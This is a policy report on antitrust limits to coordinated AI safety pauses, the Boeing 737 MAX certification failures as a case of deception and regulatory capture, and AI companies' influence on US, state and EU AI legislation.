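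A cap on training speed is the most likely of the three to be illegal *per se*, because its whole purpose is to make competitors improve their products more slowly. The developers could reply that courts reserve *per se* treatment for restraints they know well, and that no court has judged a cap on training. That might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but the developers would still have to show that the cap benefited competition.

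Common release criteria carry less legal risk, because each company decides for itself how to meet them and when it is ready. The risk depends largely on what happens when a model fails. Felstead describes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to reduce the danger. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to stop, but a formal agreement to stop could be illegal *per se*. A version with intermediate risk has each company sign a contract only with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement between developers, but one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

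To make a pause hold, developers need firm commitments, a duty to notify each other, verification and penalties for cheating. But as Felstead observes, those features would also prove to a court that the developers had an agreement and what its terms were.

Sharing test results would usually come under the rule of reason, and companies already do some of it. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint exercise. They used only models already released, which reduced the legal risk. Results for unreleased models would be more useful for safety, but a rival could also learn from them what a company was about to launch and how good it was.

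Courts call a restriction attached to a legitimate joint project an ancillary restraint, and judge it under the rule of reason if the project reasonably needs it. Two developers that test each other's unreleased models could promise not to use what they learn to improve their own products, because neither would open its models to the other without such a promise. They could not defend a cap on training speed in the same way, because they can test each other's models however fast they train them. The technology companies that agreed not to recruit each other's staff had a similar problem, because the agreements went far beyond what any joint project needed.

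### Why safety may not count as a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics banned engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead clients to choose cheap, careless work and would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a court could not accept the defence that competition itself was dangerous.

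Safety can still matter under the ruling. Companies that set a test standard can argue that it benefits competition by helping buyers compare products and buy with more confidence. Developers that slow down to protect people who aren't their customers have a harder case. When Alder and Birch agreed to wait, their customers lost $60 million, while the public avoided $200 million in expected damage. A court that considered only the market for their products would count the loss but might leave out most of the gain.

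Felstead thinks courts might treat frontier AI more leniently than engineering, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. Harm to outsiders does not distinguish AI very well, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' safety argument. The size of the possible disaster is a better reason to treat AI differently, but judges would then have to decide how likely it is, and experts disagree widely about that.

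### Joint lobbying and joint research

Competitors have broad freedom to lobby together. In the Noerr case of 1961, truckers accused railways of campaigning for laws that would harm the trucking business, much as Stigler later suspected them of doing. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid such a campaign, even if the railways wanted to destroy their competitors. This protection for joint lobbying is called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after this case and the Pennington case of 1965.

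Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a cap on training speed, although they risk a lawsuit if they agree on one themselves. They also can't use a joint slowdown to pressure Congress. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers wanted a change in the law, but they had restrained trade to get it.

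The doctrine gives little protection to companies that write standards in a private body, even if governments later adopt them. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), steel producers packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who would vote against approving plastic pipes for electrical wires. The Supreme Court refused to protect the producers because they had distorted a private vote, even though many local governments routinely turned the association's code into law. AI developers that used common release criteria to keep out a smaller rival could face a similar claim.

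A 1984 statute on joint research, now known as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), also offers partial protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual loss instead of three times that amount. It counts testing prototypes and exchanging research information as joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

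| Agreement | Likely standard | Cover under the NCRPA | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test results | Rule of reason | Probably, if it is part of joint research | An independent evaluator passes on the dangers it finds and leaves out launch plans |
| Common release criteria | Rule of reason, unless one company's failure stops the others | For the joint testing, but probably not for a promise to withhold models | Any developer can take the test, and each makes its own release decision |
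| Cap on training speed | Possibly illegal *per se* | No | The companies ask Congress to impose the cap |

### Whether cooperation on safety needs an exemption

Felstead argues for changing the law mainly because companies avoid useful cooperation even when they would probably win in court. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, further class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves. The fear of litigation is reasonable, since the subscribers sued six days after Amodei's essay, when the companies had not published any terms. It is less clear how much cooperation this fear prevents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind went ahead with their talks without an exemption.

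He proposes that Congress amend the NCRPA to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk. Each restriction would be public, temporary and open to review, and only a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, could trigger it. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged information about cyber threats. An AI version of that law would exempt the sharing of test results but not a cap on training.

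Earlier in 2026, some senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption had not become law by the time the subscribers sued in September.

Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Álvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, say companies don't need an exemption to work together on safety. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) reports that the law firm Vinson & Elkins also considers joint safety tests and sharing threat information lawful. On this view, developers could immediately do much of what Amodei wants, and requesting an exemption mostly gives them an excuse to wait.

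The former officials and Felstead disagree less than it seems. Felstead also expects many safety collaborations to survive in court. Vinson & Elkins, which has few concerns about joint testing, warns that the rule of reason is a fragile basis for an agreement to slow innovation, because a pact between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits. The hard question is therefore whether Congress should allow a joint slowdown, since existing law already leaves room for most other safety work.

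The case against allowing a joint slowdown is that the companies asking for it are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed the slowdown. Even if Amodei is sincere, Anthropic would benefit, because a slowdown would make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. It would also save the leading companies money, because each would have less reason to spend billions just to keep up.

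Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. An exemption would also take away the subscribers' right to sue, and private lawsuits matter most when the government is friendly to the industry. Exemptions can also be very hard to repeal. Congress largely exempted the insurance industry from federal antitrust law in 1945 and did not end the exemption for health insurers until 2021.

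These objections are much stronger against a general exemption than against the one Felstead proposes. He opposes a general exemption too, and a temporary one tied to a single dangerous capability would give the leading companies little opportunity to freeze the market. But someone would have to decide when the danger had passed, and if the companies supplied most of the evidence, they could prolong the exemption for as long as they liked.

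### What the agencies and Congress could do

The FTC and the Justice Department could clarify the law without Congress by replacing the collaboration guidelines they withdrew in 2024. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be willing to issue new ones. Several respondents to the agencies' 2026 inquiry asked for protection for joint safety work by AI developers. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

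Neither new guidelines nor a favourable business review letter from the Justice Department would have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit, because neither binds courts or private plaintiffs. Either would help reassure developers' lawyers, and a judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive, but only Congress can remove the risk of triple damages. The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September also gave the companies no immunity.

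Felstead prefers a law that would require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified capability threshold. A company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law might not cover foreign developers, and he considers it the least likely of his proposals in the near term.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for an AI law. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented his five central elements as a minimum. Someone would have to judge whether a model had crossed any thresholds Congress chose, and Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to do that.

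## The Boeing 737 MAX: a commercial race and a regulator that relied on the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly passengers in it, a power that no American agency has over AI models. But the FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. In March 2017 it certified the 737 MAX, which Boeing had developed quickly to match a rival. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

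### The race with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that it said would be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing did not plan to copy it. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees in January 2011 that the right answer was probably an entirely new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

That spring, the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the call made Boeing change its plans and put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. An industry analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared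 with about $10 billion for a new aircraft. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus but also promised to buy 100 of the updated 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally launched.

An updated 737 could also save airlines money on training, because pilots of the previous model might not need simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. By early 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so an FAA requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

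Avoiding simulator training for pilots became one of Boeing's design objectives. In 2013 its managers rejected a computerised check on airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. The FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training in 2016 and estimated that it would take about two hours.

### What MCAS did and what Boeing left out

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

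The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and again after the pilots corrected it. The pilots could stop this with two switches that cut power to the tail surface, but only if they recognised the problem in time.

The House committee found that Boeing had withheld or played down several important facts:

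- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or their pilots.
- In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".
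- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.
- By August 2017 Boeing knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

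### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the switches. The captain reported some of the warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

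In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. This crash also followed a false sensor reading. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

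### Why Boeing's employees worked for the regulator

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and authorities in other countries do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know its aircraft better than any official does, and the FAA has relied on them more as aircraft have become more complex. Under a system the FAA created in 2005, Boeing employees called authorised representatives checked Boeing's designs on the FAA's behalf.

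Congress encouraged delegation too. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry to improve certification. The FAA set up a committee, co-chaired by one of its managers and a Boeing employee, and then expanded delegation on the committee's advice.

The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. These counts don't show how important each task was, but the FAA relied largely on Boeing to know which ones were important. Neither the FAA nor Boeing classified MCAS as safety-critical.

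In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, reported that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process but that the FAA had still ended up with a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb. One reason was that the FAA's guidance did not properly cover new technology in an old model. Boeing's decision to update the 737 therefore also made it easier for the FAA to overlook MCAS.

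In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure". That year, one representative warned colleagues about faulty sensors and repeated activation of MCAS, the two problems that later contributed to both crashes. His colleagues dismissed the concerns, and he didn't pass them on to the FAA. The House committee notes that the rules did not always require representatives to report such concerns. A conscientious engineer could therefore have followed the rules and still left the FAA uninformed.

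### Deception or capture

In its report, the House committee blames "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and its Republican members called it "partisan". Some of the evidence fits capture, and some fits deception.

Boeing's handling of MCAS looks more like deception than regulatory capture. A company has little reason to mislead a regulator that will approve whatever the company wants. The employees who planned to present MCAS as a minor addition seem to have feared that the FAA would demand more if it understood the system.

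The best evidence of capture is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft FAA survey from 2020, 56% of staff in the aircraft certification service said that too much external influence on the agency was affecting safety. This is good evidence of influence, but Carpenter and Moss also ask whether the influence caused the harm, and neither dispute was about MCAS.

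The growth of delegation is harder to classify. Carpenter suggests judging by the statutes, and by that test the FAA was partly doing what Congress wanted. But the industry could have influenced the statutes themselves.

Deception explains the first crash better than the second. By December 2018 the FAA had its own forecast of 15 more crashes, and Boeing had admitted that it had not reassessed MCAS for failures after the redesign. The FAA said it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. Its inaction may have been deference to Boeing or bad judgement.

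Deception and capture need different remedies. A duty to disclose test results, with serious penalties for hiding them, makes it harder to deceive a regulator but does little to stop managers from overruling engineers who know of a danger. Those engineers need a way to take their objections to someone the managers don't control. Even if the company is honest and the regulator independent, the regulator needs enough engineers to understand what the company discloses. In 2021 the FAA still had limited engineering resources and had not set up thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

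After the House investigation, Congress passed a bipartisan reform (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report*, 2021). It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf. Pressure on safety staff may have continued, though. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine against Boeing, partly for interfering with safety officials' independence.

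### The criminal case

In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In January 2024, two days before that agreement was to expire, a panel came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea deal.

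In May 2025 the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Under a new deal, Boeing would pay a $243.6 million fine, add $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he thought he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026. By 1 May Boeing and the government had both told the court that its full bench did not need to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *Boeing, DOJ Say No Need For Full 5th Circ. Review Of NPA*).

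Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. In 2022 a jury had acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot of fraud over what he told the FAA about MCAS.

The families' lawyer argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that prevented both crashes. The Lion Air flight on 28 October gives this some support, since one pilot who recognised the problem was enough to save the aircraft. But a written description might not have been enough, because Boeing sent one to airlines in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash. The captain of that flight had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator.

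### Testing the causal claim

Competition and delegation were common in aviation long before the MAX. In 1978 Congress began to end federal control of airline fares and routes, including the limits on new airlines that Stigler had criticised. Airlines competed harder, and accident rates kept falling. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and the FAA delegated certification work throughout.

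This record makes it unlikely that competition or delegation alone caused the crashes, but it doesn't show that either is harmless. Accident rates were already falling before deregulation in 1978, and deregulation left the safety rules in place. Deregulation also freed airlines to compete, whereas the MAX came out of a race between manufacturers. Both crashes happened abroad, so the American figures don't include them. The House committee thinks the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

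Airbus is a closer comparison because it also put new engines on an old design in the same market. Its A320neo had no similar disaster in its first years, but Airbus launched first, so it had less reason to hurry.

The most plausible explanation is that the race and the FAA's dependence on Boeing made each other worse. The race gave Boeing a reason to avoid simulator training, which gave its employees a reason to play down MCAS, and the FAA was in a poor position to notice. This doesn't explain why Boeing relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two, since competition with Airbus didn't require that.

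### What carries over to AI

A regulator of frontier AI would also depend on the companies' knowledge, and developers would be similarly tempted to describe something new as a small change. If a rival were about to launch, for example, a developer could present a much more capable model as an update to one that had already passed its tests. A regulator that exempts minor updates should therefore see the test results and decide for itself which updates are minor. Outside auditors could help, though auditors paid by the developer may feel some of the pressure that Boeing's representatives felt.

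Customers may not correct the problem either. Southwest negotiated a discount that would apply if its pilots needed more training, and Boeing talked another airline out of simulator training. The airlines could not properly judge what they were giving up because Boeing had not told them what it knew about MCAS.

Aviation also had protections that frontier AI in the United States mostly lacks. The FAA could withhold certification and ground every MAX in the country. Independent investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia determined what happened on each flight and published their findings. Families could sue for damages, and in 2026 Boeing was facing a third federal jury trial over the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. The victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent, by contrast, may never learn which company developed the model.

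None of these protections prevented the second crash, but grounding the MAX for 20 months prevented a third while Boeing fixed the software. An AI developer can similarly withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

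## How AI companies shape the laws that govern them

Boeing exerted its influence mainly through existing rules. Most rules for frontier AI are new or still in draft, so developers can influence what they require. Legislators have reason to listen because the companies know best what their models can do and what a safeguard costs. This influence becomes regulatory capture only if the resulting law serves the companies at the public's expense.

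### Seventeen interviews about influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American and European think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table gives the six that came up most often.

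| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and remedies officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often in private |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research and supply the computing power for it |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold some facts about their systems and publicise others |
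| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' prestige or technical reputation |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence officials through the press |

One way companies set the agenda is by telling officials that regulation would let China win the AI race. They can also steer a debate into technical detail. A former congressional staffer thought officials would usually lose such debates because the companies have better figures.

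These counts reflect what the experts had noticed and don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Lobbying is easier to measure. Wei and colleagues cite the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023 and that industry had hired 85% of them.

Most of the experts worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One of the three thought developers had no reason to try, because they had not yet turned their technology into a successful business. That reason is weaker now that the leading developers sell their models on a large scale.

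Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but the United States had hardly any frontier AI law to capture at the time. The experts also named 14 different goals that regulation should serve, and people who disagree about the goal will also disagree about whether companies have diverted regulation from it.

### What companies tell regulators and senators

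Later studies examined public records instead of asking experts. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments that people and organisations sent to American agencies about 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI. After removing very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

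At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. This is evidence against the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. Trade associations, which often represent businesses, cited 3.3 times as many legal sources as the businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to them.

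Organisations of every kind cited their own work. Just 38 of them, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55% of these citations.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, but they cite a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which found that when agencies mentioned a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. A company that can discuss a rule with officials in person also may not need to cite sources in its written comments. Public comments may therefore be a poor place to look for influence.

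Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed 15 hours of testimony about AI from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 and found three recurring ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. Senators sometimes dropped the companies' own caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

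Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of 16. But the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them solely from the industry and another five with past or partial ties to it. Senators may also have believed in AI's benefits before any executive testified. Blumenthal said a pause was unlikely, but in September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models, which suggests he thought government could act.

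Companies can also use safety as an argument against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) distinguishes technology that helps a company avoid an existing law from technology that helps it influence a future one. End-to-end encryption, an example of the first kind, protects users' messages, but the company can't read them and so can't hand them to an investigator. Safety testing can influence future law. In a 2024 letter on a California bill, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described the early state of AI testing as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

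Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people, and they did not measure how often the arguments succeed. Amodei's argument was convenient for Anthropic but also reasonable, because a law that required a bad test could do harm. We can judge his sincerity by what Anthropic supported once testing had improved. In 2026 it drafted a federal bill that would make outside evaluation compulsory.

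### California's two attempts

Amodei was writing about SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against their models causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut the models down. The bill would have let the state sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

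Anthropic asked the legislature to drop most of that power to sue early, along with a planned new regulator. In August 2024 it largely did what Anthropic wanted, and Wiener said publicly that some of the amendments came from the company. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. These amendments are easier to trace to one company than any other change discussed here.

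OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, large parts of the industry fought even this narrow measure "with all their might". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky. Prominent academics and members of Congress had also opposed the bill, so we can't tell whose opposition persuaded him.

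A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got much less, since the law lets the state accept a suitable federal standard only for reporting incidents.

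The move from SB 1047 to SB 53 suited the companies, because a duty to publish a safety plan costs less than a duty to prevent disasters. But after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed an expert group, which emphasised transparency, and SB 53 followed its advice. To blame the companies for the weaker law, we would need evidence that they influenced the experts or that Newsom would have signed a stronger one without pressure from them.

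### New York's law before and after

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in 2026.

| | Act as passed in June 2025 | Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $100 million on training computation | Mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
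| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Dedicated state office | No | Yes |

Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the original bill, and many wanted a single national standard instead. The amended law moved towards their position, because it is close to California's and carries much lower penalties than the original bill. Hochul said she wanted the two states to share a benchmark. A shared benchmark is useful because a company that operates in both states can write one safety plan.

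The timing suggests that lobbying mattered. The legislature had already approved the stronger version, and the changes came while the governor was deciding whether to sign. But the companies did not get everything they wanted. New York created an office to oversee developers and kept the 72-hour deadline, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the lower fines will make companies less careful.

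### Europe's law and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk, as TIME later reported. According to Yew and Judge, Google argued that privacy technologies would make it hard to show that its training data met the draft law's standards or to give officials direct access to that data.

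The argument then turned to whether general-purpose models should have binding rules of their own. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment with the help of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had become an adviser and shareholder. In separate interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts brought up his case as an example of the revolving door between government and industry.

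Mistral's lobbying plausibly led France to take its position, though France also had its own reasons to protect a national company. The final Act still made the rules binding. It exempted open-source models from some duties, except for the most powerful models, so Mistral got only part of what it wanted.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. One draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament protested. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the final code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies did not write the code to suit themselves.

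Companies have had more success since then. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A year later the European Union delayed most of the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, which would have justified some delay even without lobbying.

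Tech Policy Press' *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* objects to related changes in personal data rules, arguing that small firms will struggle to document the required safeguards while the dominant companies in effect get "a green light to process sensitive data at scale". That advantage would last, unlike the delay to the standards.

### Overriding the states

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies have an ordinary reason to want it: complying with 50 different laws is expensive. But if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place, companies also lose most of their obligations.

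In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Several large technology companies and investors wanted federal law to override state laws, but Amodei publicly opposed the ban. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to one.

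President Trump then acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. This was close to what many companies had asked for, but Trump had long argued that regulation would slow America down, so their lobbying may have made little difference. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and New York kept an amended version of its AI law.

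The main bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in June 2026. It would require incident reports and independent audits. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has been rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict than it is. States could then set stricter rules than Congress, which would defeat much of the companies' purpose in seeking pre-emption.

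### Money and the 2026 elections

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. Meta's total includes lobbying on social media and other issues, so the gap overstates the difference in their lobbying on AI.

AI companies and their investors fund campaign groups to shape AI laws. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules in place of state ones, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Meta has funded its own groups, mostly to influence state elections.

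Political spending can influence legislators who never receive any of it. In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets too, whether or not Bores won. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to oppose certain candidates had a similar effect, because many officials took it as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

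Opponents of regulation did not get the Congress they wanted in the elections of November 2026. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, won a seat in the House.

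This doesn't show that the money was wasted. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the poll combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. Campaign money can also change which candidates reach the general election, or what they promise. But such an unfavourable Congress would be surprising if companies could simply buy AI policy.

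Many new members of Congress want rules far stricter than any company has proposed. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a new agency exists. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so companies can still block a law by persuading him to veto it.

### Whether strict rules protect the leaders

In 2023 Altman suggested to the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. Critics accused him of trying to shut out competitors, and most developers that ask for rules have faced the same accusation. Dickinson, who expects large companies to benefit from new technology laws, would rather leave most harm from AI to the courts and the ordinary law on injury, fraud and contracts.

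Accusations of regulatory capture can also be self-serving. A LessWrong post, *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, describes how companies make them to defeat rules they don't want. Wei and colleagues suspected the same of some of the investors and executives who made the charge in 2023. We therefore have to look at how a particular proposal would affect newcomers.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is a good test because a leading developer wrote it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The policy framework behind the bill applies these duties only to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

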